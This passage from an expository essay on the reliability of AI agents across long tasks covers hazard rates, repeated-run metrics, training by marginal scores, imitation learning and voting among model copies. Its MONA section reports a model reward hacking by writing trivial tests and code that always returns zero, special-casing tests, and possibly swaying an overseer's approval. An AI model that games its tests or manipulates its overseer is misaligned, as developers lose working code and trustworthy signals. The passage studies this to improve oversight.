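| 8 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 6% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 0.002% | 25% | 4% |

The hourly chance of failure in the last column falls from 27% to 4%, although it stays at about 4% on easy tasks and 50% on hard ones. Most failures on one-hour tasks happen on the hard ones. By eight hours, the agent fails almost all the hard tasks, so any further decline in the overall success rate comes from the easy ones.

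Ord described this effect in a footnote to his 2025 essay, where he wrote that a constant hazard might hold for every task even if it isn't visible in the aggregate. He raised the same possibility for the human data, which combine people of different ability. The low k of 0.37 for people may therefore reflect differences between them rather than an unusual ability to recover from mistakes.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that whenever b is 1 or less, METR's log-logistic curve can be produced exactly by a mixture of tasks with constant hazards or by one with rising hazards. The curve alone is therefore not enough to tell which kind of hazard the tasks have. b is 1 or less exactly when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is easy to check for a published curve. In METR's 2025 data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had horizons of 15 and 59 minutes, almost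 exactly on this boundary. Zhao also simulated tasks with a constant hazard and varying difficulty, then fitted a Weibull curve to the pooled results. The fitted k was 0.53, lower than the 0.6 that had changed Ord's mind.

OpenAI's records of real research tasks show the same pattern. Agents succeeded in 46% of tasks that took two to four hours and 35% of tasks twice that length. If the hazard were constant and all tasks were alike, the second figure would be about 21%, since doubling the length squares the success rate. But agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training and only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. Differences this large between tasks could explain the slow decline without any change in the hazard during a task.

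If the hazard falls within each task, supervising an agent is most useful near the beginning of a task. If it falls only because the data mix tasks of different difficulty, an agent on a task known to be hard is as likely to fail in its eighth hour as in its first, and the supervisor should sort tasks by difficulty instead.

### Several runs of the same task

A 50% success rate could mean that an agent completes each task half the time, or that it always completes half the tasks and never the other half. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

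Researchers use two measures to tell these cases apart. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k runs succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, whose users need the same request handled correctly every time. For a single task with success rate p and independent runs, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ. Averaged over many tasks, the two measures depend on how success is distributed:

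| Measure | Every task succeeds half the time | A third always, a third never, a third half the time |
|---|---|---|
| success in one run | 50% | 50% |
| pass@4 | 94% | 65% |
| pass^4 | 6% | 35% |

In the first case, the agent can solve almost every task with repeated attempts, as long as someone can recognise a successful one. In the second, the agent is much more consistent, but more attempts don't help with a third of the tasks.

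The two measures can differ greatly for the same model. *i underestimated ai capabilities again* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 long tasks in METR's collection at least some of the time, but only four reliably. A company with good tests could use such a model for most of the 14 by running it until a result passes, while a company that has to accept whatever the model delivers could safely use it for only four.

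The 1,000-token program with a fatal error rate of 0.1% per token works 37% of the time. If that rate holds in every run, four runs produce at least one working program 84% of the time and four working programs 1.8% of the time. The first figure matters to someone who ordered one program, and the second to someone who has the agent write a new program every week with nobody to check it.

An evaluator with a limited number of runs should estimate pass^k as the share of all groups of k runs in which every run succeeded, rather than raise the observed success rate to the power k. If an agent succeeds in four of six runs, both runs succeeded in six of the 15 possible pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 40%. Squaring 4/6 gives 44%. Squaring gives too high a result on average because random variation in the observed rate increases the average of its square. Only one pair contains two failures,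 so the estimate of pass@2 is 14/15, or 93%.

Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs in METR's data agree more often than they would if they were independent. Zhao reports that all of a model's runs on the same task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected under independence. Merlet Echavarría used the same data to measure the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all of four runs. According to Zhao, the ordinary horizon is on average 2.3 to 2.4 times as long. If that ratio applied to the agent with a 12-hour horizon, that agent would have a 50% chance of succeeding in all four runs on tasks of about five hours.

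### Whether the risk falls during a task

Repeated runs also avoid the problem of mixed tasks. If the hazard is constant and an agent completes a task with probability p, it completes a task of the same kind and twice the length with probability p². Two independent runs of the original task also both succeed with probability p², so under a constant hazard, pass^2 at any length equals the ordinary success rate at twice that length. This holds for each task, and for any mixture of tasks that is the same at all lengths. In the example with easy and hard tasks, pass^2 for one-hour tasks is the average of 0.92 and 0.25, or 58%, which is also the success rate for two-hour tasks.

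Pass^2, the chance that two runs both succeed, equals the single-run success rate on tasks less than twice as long if the hazard rises during a task, and more than twice as long if it falls. Requiring four runs to all succeed would make the horizon four times shorter if the hazard were constant, and ten times shorter if it fell within each task with a k of 0.6. Merlet Echavarría's ratio of about 2.3 or 2.4 therefore suggests a rising hazard, with a k of about 1.6.

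Zhao applied the two-run comparison to METR's public data, which cover 20 models in the newer release and 33 in the older one. None of the main analyses gave statistically clear evidence of a falling hazard. For all five of the strongest models in the older release, the results pointed to a rising hazard. This remained true when Zhao compared only runs that METR had started at different times, to exclude agreement caused by shared conditions such as a faulty server.

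The evidence for a rising hazard is weaker than the evidence against Ord's revised view. In the newer release, runs from different times could be compared for five of the strongest models, and the result was clear for three. When Zhao used only tasks that people had timed, he found no clear result for any of the ten strongest models. Runs may also agree for reasons that persist from one day to the next, which would make the hazard appear to rise. The comparison also assumes that a long task is like a short one continued. If long tasks are instead harder for AI from the start, in a way that the time people take doesn't reflect, success rates would fall in the same way even though the risk doesn't increase during the task.

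Testing the same task at several lengths, as Zhao recommends, would settle the question. A client could do this on a small scale by stopping an agent at fixed points and testing what it has written so far. Suppose two agents each write the 1,000-token program 100 times, and the client records how many programs are still free of fatal errors:

| Tokens written | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 90 | 74 |
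| 500 | 81 | 69 |
| 750 | 73 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 66 | 66 |

Both agents have the same success rate, but agent A loses about a tenth of its intact programs in every quarter, while agent B makes most of its fatal errors at the start. The client could test agent B's first 250 tokens and restart it whenever they are wrong. This would help much less with agent A. Self-conditioning doesn't affect these counts, because it begins only after the first error.

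### When steady progress looks like a jump

The choice of score also affects how progress appears over time. The all-or-nothing score that Schaeffer and colleagues examined made steady progress in arithmetic look like a sudden leap, and the product formula shows how this happens. Suppose each new version of a model halves the fatal error rate per token:

| Fatal error rate per token | Correct tokens | 1,000-token programs that work | 50% horizon in tokens |
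|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 99.2% | 0.03% | 86 |
| 0.4% | 99.6% | 2% | 173 |
| 0.2% | 99.8% | 14% | 346 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 37% | 693 |
| 0.05% | 99.95% | 61% | 1,386 |

The model improved by the same factor with each version, doubling its horizon each time. But the first two versions almost never completed a whole program, while the next three improved rapidly, and the share of correct tokens hardly changed throughout. A developer can better predict the next version by tracking the error rate or the horizon, because the success rate on a fixed set of long tasks may stay near zero until shortly before the system becomes useful.

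The jump still matters in practice. A client who pays 1,000 euros for a working program and nothing for a broken one would pay an average of 18 euros per program from the second version and 606 from the fifth. The all-or-nothing score measures what this client is paying for. A score that counts wrong tokens would give nearly full marks to a program with `<` in place of `>`, even if the program charged every customer the wrong price. The all-or-nothing score is therefore better for deciding whether to rely on a system now, though the smooth score is better for predicting when it will become reliable.

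## Training a policy when the value is not an average over steps

The LessWrong commenter doubted that training on scores for single decisions could produce a policy that is good as a whole. Christiano replied that an overseer can score each decision by its marginal impact, meaning how much it changes the expected value of the finished result. This requires the overseer to know something about the decisions that come later.

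### Three parts for one prize

Christiano himself raised a difficult case, in which a prize requires getting three things right and a system gets none of them right. Getting only one right earns nothing, so a system that improves one thing at a time is stuck at a local optimum, where no small change helps although a large one would.

Suppose the prize is the 1,000 euros for a program, which now has three parts that must all work. Its expected worth is 1,000 × p₁ × p₂ × p₃, where each p is the success rate of one part. In euros, perfecting the parts one after another gives:

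| Success rate of each part at the start | Worth at the start | One part perfect | Two parts perfect | All three perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 125 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 729 | 810 | 900 | 1,000 |

Suppose a task is worth 1,000 euros only if all three of its parts succeed, and each part independently succeeds 10% of the time. Perfecting one part adds 9 euros to the expected value, perfecting a second adds 90, and perfecting the last adds 900. If each part cost 50 euros to perfect, a developer who looked only at the next gain would perfect none of them and miss a profit of 849 euros.

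Christiano leaves this problem to the overseer, who can base the scores on what the system will do after training instead of what it does now. Suppose the overseer expects each of the other two parts to work 90% of the time after training. A working part then earns a credit of 0.9 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 810 euros, even while the system still fails at the others. If the forecast is wrong and the system never learns the other parts, its programs will still be useless, even though it has learned to write one part well.

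The forecast makes a similar difference to the 1,000-token program in which every error is fatal. The first mistake costs whatever chance of success the program still had, and that depends on the error rate at the remaining tokens:

| Position of the first mistake | Cost if later tokens have an error rate of 1% | Cost if later tokens have an error rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| token 1 | 4 cents | 905 euros |
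| token 500 | 7 euros | 951 euros |
| token 900 | 366 euros | 990 euros |

If the current system has an error rate of 1% per token, a mistake at the first token hardly matters, because the system would almost certainly have spoiled the program later anyway. An overseer who expects training to bring the rate down to 0.01% would penalize that mistake by nearly the full value of a working program. This gives a strong training signal against early mistakes, and training can reduce errors at later tokens as more runs reach them intact.

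### When marginal scores add up

Researchers call the identity behind marginal scoring the performance difference lemma and usually credit it to a 2002 paper by Sham Kakade and John Langford. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, use the same sum in one of their proofs. For an old policy π and a new policy π′, it is

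U(π′) − U(π) = Σ E[Q(s, π′) − Q(s, π)],

where the sum runs over all steps. Q(s, π′) is the expected final value if π′ chooses the output in situation s and some fixed policy then finishes the task. Q(s, π) is the same with π choosing the output. The identity is exact if one of the two policies determines which situations occur and the other finishes the task.

Take a program with two tokens, and suppose training raises the success rate at each from 50% to 100%. The true gain is 0.75, because the value rises from 0.25 to 1. The marginal scores add up to this gain in two of the four possible combinations:

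| Policy that reaches the situations | Policy that finishes the task | Gain at token 1 | Gain at token 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| old | old | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| new | new | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| new | old | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| old | new | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The last row corresponds to Christiano's proposal, in which the current system makes the mistakes and the overseer evaluates each one as if the trained system would finish the work. With the three-part prize, the first wrong part costs the full 1,000 euros and the other two cost nothing because the program is already broken, so the total is again exact.

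Christiano's reply is therefore mathematically sound, but it requires a lot from the overseer, who has to notice the first mistake and predict the success rate of a system that doesn't exist yet. The plan in *Paul's research agenda FAQ* would give the overseer some help in noticing the mistake by also training the AI to explain its actions in as much detail as the overseer wants. The overseer would thoroughly check a random sample of these explanations.

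Christiano also corrected the commenter about the catastrophe term, which he intended to keep importance weights from growing too large, not to fix nonlinearity. Suppose one decision in a million puts a million euros at stake and every other decision puts one euro at stake. A sample of 10,000 decisions has a 99% chance of containing none of the rare ones, and if it does contain one, that rating will outweigh all the others combined. A developer can avoid this by making the rare decisions half of the training examples and scaling their scores down to compensate for the oversampling. Each example then has a weight of about two euros.

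This requires the developer to recognise the rare decisions and produce enough examples of them. When a disaster is too rare or too damaging for the developer to do this, the catastrophe term replaces the huge weight.

### Learning from an expert's work

A developer can avoid scores by training a model to imitate an expert. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation, the developer trains the model on records of the expert's work to predict the expert's next action at each point.

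The model practises only in situations the expert reached, so after it departs from the expert's choices it may face situations it has never seen. In the worst case, it then errs at every remaining step. Let ε be the average share of steps at which the model would depart from the expert's choice in the situations the expert reached. Over T steps, the probability that the model departs at all is at most Tε, and a departure leads to errors at no more than T steps. The model's mistakes therefore add at most T²ε to the expected total loss, if the loss at each step is between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell proved this bound in earlier work.

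Ross and colleagues give a formula for a task in which the expected number of wrong items grows quadratically with the length of the sequence. A model predicts each item from the one before, and one mistake makes all later items wrong until another mistake reverses it. If the model has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each item, it gets about 5 of 100 items wrong on average and about 284 of 1,000, so a sequence ten times longer has about sixty times as many wrong items.

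The bound is smaller for a program that either works or doesn't. A departure can at most make the program worthless, however many wrong tokens follow it, so the expected loss is at most Tε times the value of a working program, where Tε is the sum of the error rates at all steps.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. A model first learns from the expert's records. It then does the task itself, while the expert records the right action for every situation the model reaches. A new model trains on all the records collected so far, and the cycle repeats. In early rounds the expert may also take some of the actions, because a poor model would reach situations that a better one never will.

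After enough rounds, the policy's loss exceeds the expert's by at most uTε plus a constant. ε is the error rate that the best single policy could achieve over all the situations the models reached, and u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover with a loss of three steps, u is 3. With T = 1,000 steps and ε = 0.1%, the main term is 3 wrong steps, compared with 1,000 for behaviour cloning.

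DAgger is therefore most useful when errors are repairable. It could teach a programming model how to continue after leaving out a bracket, which would raise the repair rate r. If the model has deleted a customer's only copy of a database, even an expert can't recover it, and u is the full value of the work. DAgger also needs an expert available throughout training, which is much more expensive than collecting old records.

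### When length stops mattering

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that behaviour cloning can do much better than the older bound suggests. Their version uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the expected shortfall is at most of this order:

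| Reward | One policy shared by all steps | A separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| total reward at most R | R log N / n | H R log N / n |
| up to 1 per step | H log N / n | H² log N / n |

H is the number of steps, n is the number of demonstrations, and N is the number of policies the model could learn, or in the last column, the number it could learn at each step. The top left cell, which fits a program with a fixed price and a single model that writes every token, does not depend on H.

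Suppose there are a million candidate policies, including the expert's, and training picks one that agrees with all of 1,000 demonstrations. A candidate that departs from the expert somewhere in 2% of programs has a chance of 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, about 1 in 600 million, of agreeing with all 1,000. The chance that any such candidate among the million does so is below 0.2%. The chosen policy therefore almost certainly reproduces the expert's program at least 98% of the time, whether the programs have 10 tokens or 1,000. The older analysis lost this information by estimating the share of wrong steps and multiplying it by the length.

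The result doesn't help a system whose error rate per token is fixed. A policy that departs from the expert in 2% of programs has an error rate of about 0.2% per token if the programs have 10 tokens, and 0.002% if they have 1,000. The same number of demonstrations can produce a lower error rate per token when they are longer, because longer demonstrations contain more evidence against a bad policy. A model that still has an error rate of 0.1% per token after training will fail at long programs as the product formula predicts.

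The assumptions are also strong. One of the candidates must match the expert exactly, and large projects may need a much bigger set of candidates than small ones. Experts who vary their choices, as programmers do, are harder to imitate. Foster and colleagues prove that when each step can earn a reward of up to 1, the quadratic penalty is unavoidable for such experts without some further condition, such as the ability to recover from a wrong action.

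In experiments by Foster and colleagues with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between the model and the expert did not widen as tasks got longer, and in the game it narrowed slightly. Results for text generation were similar but less clear. Foster and colleagues also prove that methods like DAgger can't improve on behaviour cloning in general without further assumptions. They still expect such methods to help in practice, and think the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain why.

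### Reward for the finished program

Imitation can at best match the expert, so developers use reinforcement learning to go further. The model writes a complete program, a computer runs the tests, and the attempt gets a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The average reward is then the task success rate, as far as the tests can measure it. Developers don't have to work out the value of each token, because the test result already reflects the combined effect of errors at individual tokens.

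The drawback is that successes may be very rare. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each right 80% of the time, it succeeds in 0.8²⁰ of attempts, or about one in 87. The other 86 all get a reward of zero, whether the program failed at the second step or the last. On average, about 16 of their 20 steps are right if errors don't affect later steps.

Many training methods compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce the better ones. With eight attempts per task, 91% of these groups would contain no success, so there would be no better attempt to reinforce. With 64 attempts, 48% of the groups would still contain no success.

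A grader who checks individual steps can learn something from every attempt. If training on step scores raises the success rate per step from 80% to 95%, the model completes 36% of its attempts, and the reward for finished programs becomes informative. This suggests using step scores mainly at the beginning of training. Christiano similarly recommended treating any partial credit as a hint that training follows at first and gradually abandons for the true reward.

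Rewarding results can also teach a model to make the outputs of different steps consistent with each other. For example, if a program passes its tests only when all its parts write dates in the same order, the model can learn that convention even if no overseer has listed it. But the model may also learn combinations of steps that earn a high reward without doing what the developer wanted, which researchers call reward hacking.

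### An overseer who looks ahead

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of training on a programming task designed to invite this kind of cheating. A version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a problem, then wrote code to pass them. The model received one reward for valid and correct tests, regardless of how much they covered, and another for code that passed the tests it had written.

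Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the earlier step with the later reward. The model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as checking that an empty list gives zero, and then code that always returned zero. It earned a high measured reward but scored low on separate, high-quality tests.

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It trains each step only on that step's own reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later:

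score of a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer may predict consequences but may not use the actual outcome. Averaged over ten training runs, the model trained this way earned a lower measured reward but did much better on the separate tests.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that writing thorough tests earns 1 point and writing trivial ones earns 0.9. Passing the tests then earns another point, and the code passes thorough tests 60% of the time and trivial ones always. Ordinary training favors trivial tests because their expected total is 1.9, compared with 1.6 for thorough ones. MONA counts only the points for writing the tests at the first step, so it favors thorough ones.

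The example also depends on the 0.1-point advantage for thorough tests. In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, one of the researchers, said that a language model had graded the tests and probably scored comprehensive ones somewhat higher, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. Filan objected that without this advantage, trivial tests would earn as much as thorough ones, and the outcome would depend on which kind the model being trained already tended to write. Lindner replied that human overseers would also find trivial tests odd and rate them a little lower. That seems reasonable for tests that people can read, but less certain for work they don't understand.

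Farquhar and colleagues define multi-step reward hacking as a strategy in which at least two steps are jointly necessary for the high reward. Christiano's prize has the same structure. A system that gets credit only for single steps is not trained to begin a combination that is rewarded only later, and MONA uses this limit to prevent multi-step reward hacking. The same limit also blocks good combinations that the overseer fails to foresee. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top Go players but was brilliant. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025 because they considered the risks from those systems still limited.

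MONA doesn't prevent cheating within one step. The model sometimes wrote code with a special case for each test, so the researchers added a penalty for long solutions. MONA also relies on the overseer's forecast of where a step will lead, so a model may gain by making a step look more promising than it is. Filan described an objection that Richard Ngo raised in 2020, in which an AI writes the first paragraph of a book and the overseer approves it because the imagined book will sell well, without realising that the book will be propaganda. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves an incentive to influence the overseer's approval, but they found that even noisy forecasts could work well in their experiments.

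### Projects longer than one episode

Even when training rewards whole episodes, the value of a long project is not a linear function of how well each episode goes, but this often does little harm. If a project needs 50 independent programs to all work, raising the success rate of any one raises the success rate of the project. Rewarding each program separately misestimates the size of this gain but still pushes training in the right direction.

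Rewarding each program on its own can even push the policy in the wrong direction when one program affects later ones. Suppose the third of 50 programs works 90% of the time if the model writes it carefully and 95% if it takes a shortcut, such as storing data in an undocumented format. The shortcut lowers the success rate of each of the 47 later programs from 99% to 98%. A reward for each program on its own favours the shortcut, but if the first two programs work, the whole project succeeds 37% of the time with the shortcut and 56% with the careful version.

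The developer could reward only complete projects, since a computer can test 50 programs together even if no human overseer could judge them efficiently. But at a success rate of 90% per program, the model has to write about 9,700 programs for every project that succeeds. Alternatively, an overseer could notice the undocumented format and give the program a lower score. For very long projects, this may be the only option. Christiano wrote that reinforcement learning can't learn to handle consequences 40 years away, so the reward has to include the overseer's predictions of them.

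He also argued that any decision-maker faces these difficulties, so they count against his plan only if a rival AI copes with them better. The commenter had suggested that systems trained on feedback might be too limited for long-term reasoning, but conceded that evolution, which also works by feedback, eventually produced animals capable of it. Christiano thought his plan could compete with a rival AI if the overseer could use everything the rival would know about long-term consequences. A central part of that task is getting an AI to explain its reasoning in terms people can understand, which *Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes as a major open problem.

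## Dividing the task and adding redundancy

Christiano's plan for training AI also depends on dividing the work. Many copies of a weak assistant each handle a small part of a hard question, and together they give a better answer than one copy could. A new assistant learns to imitate the group, and its copies then form a more capable group. In 2016 Christiano pointed out that this process makes the system less reliable. If an answer depends on ten decisions, each with a 1% chance of an error that ruins the answer, about 10% of answers will be bad.

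Repeating the process sharply increases the failure rate. An assistant that imitates the first group perfectly also reproduces its failure rate, so the next group fails 63% of the time. Each answer from the group after that depends on 1,000 decisions, so its success rate is 0.004%, the same as for the 1,000-token program with an error rate of 1% per token.

Decomposition, which means dividing a task into smaller tasks and combining their answers, doesn't by itself make a long task more reliable. If the error rate per token stays the same, a program made of ten 100-token functions that must all work fails as often as a single 1,000-token program. Decomposition helps if it lowers that error rate, for instance by giving each agent less text to read, or if it produces pieces small enough to check or repeat.

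### Three agents and a vote

Christiano used the term reliability amplification for turning a policy that usually works into one that works much more reliably. He proposed drawing three agents at random and letting them discuss the decision. Each agent then proposes an action and votes for every proposal it approves of. The group picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

Suppose each agent has a probability ε of being bad, meaning that it works against the user. With ε at 1%, two or more of the three agents are bad about 0.03% of the time, and the group then fails. Exactly one is bad about 3% of the time, and the outcome depends on whether the two good agents can recognise the bad proposal. If they do no better than chance, the group adopts it a third of the time and fails about 1% of the time overall, the same rate as a single agent. If the group adopts it only a tenth of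 the time, the failure rate falls to about 0.3%. If the group never adopts it, the failure rate is about 3ε², or 0.03%, and reducing ε tenfold reduces that rate a hundredfold.

Ordinary redundancy, such as three flight computers that compare their results, relies on all working copies giving the same right answer. Christiano's agents may have tasks with many good answers. In his example, each agent picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If the agents with good answers can't recognise each other's answers as good, voting can't reduce the failure rate below 1%.

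The agents must also have similar abilities. A malicious superintelligence that deliberates with two well-meaning humans will probably get its way even though it has only one vote. When a task takes many steps, the agents also need a shared plan. Three agents may each have a sound but different design for a program. If the group adopts one agent's first file, only that agent knows how the rest should fit, and the other two can't take over if it fails later. Christiano proposes that the agents agree on a plan that any of them could continue, though negotiating it leaves less time for the task.

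He hoped that alternating between combining and voting would increase both ability and reliability. The order matters a great deal. Suppose that each answer combines ten decisions, that groups of three vote, and that good agents always agree. Starting from an error rate of 1%, the failure rate of the finished answers is:

| Round | Vote on each decision, then combine | Combine decisions, then vote on answers |
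|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 0.03% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.0002% | 86% |

The calculation assumes that failures depend on which agents happen to be drawn. If each copy instead answers a particular question wrongly 60% of the time, a majority of three will be wrong 65% of the time. Christiano treated such questions as a separate problem.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann analysed a similar problem for computing hardware in a paper published in 1956. He asked whether a machine could compute reliably if each of its components gave the wrong output with probability ε. One of his solutions was to carry every signal on three lines and regularly pass the three signals to components that output the majority value. These voting components also fail with probability ε. If each incoming signal is wrong with probability η, the outgoing signal is wrong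 with probability

η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

The expression in the last bracket is the chance that at least two of the three incoming signals are wrong. With ε at 1%, repeated votes keep a signal's error rate at about 1.03%. Once ε reaches one sixth, the votes no longer remove errors as fast as the voting components add them, and the error rate drifts towards 50%, where the signal carries no information. In a complete machine, the components that compute between votes also make errors, and von Neumann's construction for such a machine required ε to be below about 0.7%.

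An AI system can count votes with an ordinary program that almost never makes a mistake, so von Neumann's limit for the voting components hardly matters. But the copies that vote must still be right more than half the time if the wrong ones all give the same answer. When another language model has to judge which proposal is best, the voting component is unreliable again.

### Three copies write the program

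Suppose three copies of the model each predict the next token of the 1,000-token program, and all continue from the majority prediction. If each copy errs independently on 1% of tokens, two or more copies are wrong on 0.03% of them. The success rate rises from 0.004% to 74%, but this takes three times as much computation.

Now suppose that each step also has a 0.1% chance of misleading all copies in the same way, perhaps because the client's instructions are ambiguous at that point:

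| Copies | Programs that work if errors are independent | Programs that work if 0.1% of steps also mislead all copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | 0.002% |
| 3 | 74% | 27% |
| 5 | 99% | 36% |
| 7 | 99.97% | 37% |

More copies remove nearly all the independent errors but none of the shared ones, so the success rate can't exceed 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%.

The size of the piece on which the copies vote is just as important. With independent errors at 1% per token and three copies, the results are:

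| Piece on which the copies vote | Chance that one copy gets it right | Programs that work |
|---|---|---|
| token | 99% | 74% |
| line of 10 tokens | 90% | 7% |
| function of 100 tokens | 37% | 0.0007% |

Voting on functions is worse than not voting, because each copy gets a function wrong more often than right and a majority needs two correct copies. Voting on tokens is difficult because several tokens may be acceptable at the same point. For example, the votes may split between `>` and `>=` even though both lead to a correct function.

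### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues divided the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, into the smallest possible steps and used voting to decide each one. Leading models of the time usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks and failed with more.

The MAKER system sends a model a separate request for each move. Each request contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns the next move and the resulting position. The request omits all moves before the previous one, so old reasoning and mistakes don't build up in the text the model reads.

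For each move, the system collects answers until one answer is ahead of every other by k votes. If each answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers are the same, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Raising this to the power of the number of moves gives the chance of a perfect solution. The assumption that all wrong answers agree is the worst case, because wrong votes spread over several answers are easier to beat. For a 95% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle, the formula gives:

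| Error rate per answer | Required lead (k) | Average number of votes per move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 3 |
| 1% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 8 | 10 |
| 40% | 42 | 210 |

The required lead grows very slowly with the length of the task. With an error rate of 10%, a lead of 5 is enough for 1,000 moves and a lead of 8 for a million. The total cost is approximately

c × s × k / (v × (2p − 1)),

where c is the cost of one answer, s is the number of moves and v is the share of answers that the system accepts as valid. Since k grows with the logarithm of s, a task a thousand times longer costs only somewhat more than a thousand times as much.

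This holds only if each request covers a single move. If each answer contained 500 moves, with an error rate of 1% per move, fewer than one answer in 100 would be entirely correct, and the expected cost would be over a hundred times higher.

MAKER also throws away answers that are in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Long answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much. Discarding them and the badly formatted ones helped mainly by reducing the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

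The researchers chose GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small OpenAI model, because their formula predicted it would cost much less than more capable models. In a trial on 10,000 random moves, two independent runs never made an error on the same move. With k set to 3, the full system then solved the puzzle without error.

The move at step 10,241 came closest to failing, and its vote took 18 rounds. Some answers misread a list of disks and mistook the bottom disk of a peg for the top one. They all moved disk 13 onto a smaller disk, which is illegal. But they recorded the resulting position in different ways, so the system split their votes among different answers. Meyerson and colleagues found no obvious reason why a few moves were so much harder than the rest. If most answers had made the same mistake on even one move, it could have ruined the whole run.

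The puzzle suited the method unusually well. The prompt gave the model a strategy with two rules: if the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The model therefore didn't have to plan. Each move had one right answer, so a program could compare votes character by character. The position of the disks contained all the information necessary for the next request, and the researchers could measure the error rate beforehand because they knew the correct move at every position. They say that a program can solve the puzzle and that they were testing execution, not planning. By contrast, a client who orders new software usually can't provide such a plan, and two correct functions rarely match character by character.

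### Copies that make the same mistakes

Engineers tried redundancy in software long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program independently and the computer takes a vote on the results. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and that a few kinds of fault explained most of the joint failures. Programmers with similar training tend to misread a specification in the same way. Les Hatton later showed that several versions can be more reliable than one even though their failures aren't independent.

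Language models make additional versions of a program easy to produce, but the versions no longer come from separate human teams. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that an operator can instead vary the model, the programming language and the prompt.

Using different models for redundancy may not help much, because their errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, versus the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, as did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

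Researchers often express this as a number of effective votes. If N voters err equally often and the average correlation between the errors of any two is ρ (0 for independent errors, 1 if they always err together), the panel is worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent voters. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which studies competition mathematics, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which are worth 2.6 independent ones. Adding more attempts could never bring the number above 1/0.3, or 3.3. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proves the corresponding result that random variation in the vote doesn't disappear, however many voters take part, if the correlation persists. Giving each attempt a different strategy, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, did not solve the problem in the mathematics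 study.

Two studies measured panels of language models that judge the work of other AI systems. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and the panel did not clearly outperform its best member. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges with an average correlation of 0.21 were worth about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation among the most capable judges was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The most accurate panel tested combined them with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

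The number of effective votes can understate the risk that shared errors pose to a long task. In the example where 0.1% of steps mislead every copy, the correlation between the errors of two copies is only about 0.09. This may matter little for a single decision, but over 1,000 steps it lowers the success rate of three copies from 74% to 27%. An operator needs to know how often most of the copies make the same error at the same step, which an average correlation doesn't measure.

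A vote among models can't correct an error they all make. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in the comparison answered incorrectly, though the answer key may have been wrong for some of them. The models of 2026 may do better on those questions and still share other errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of questions the vote was wrong even though at least one model was right.

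### When agents pass errors on

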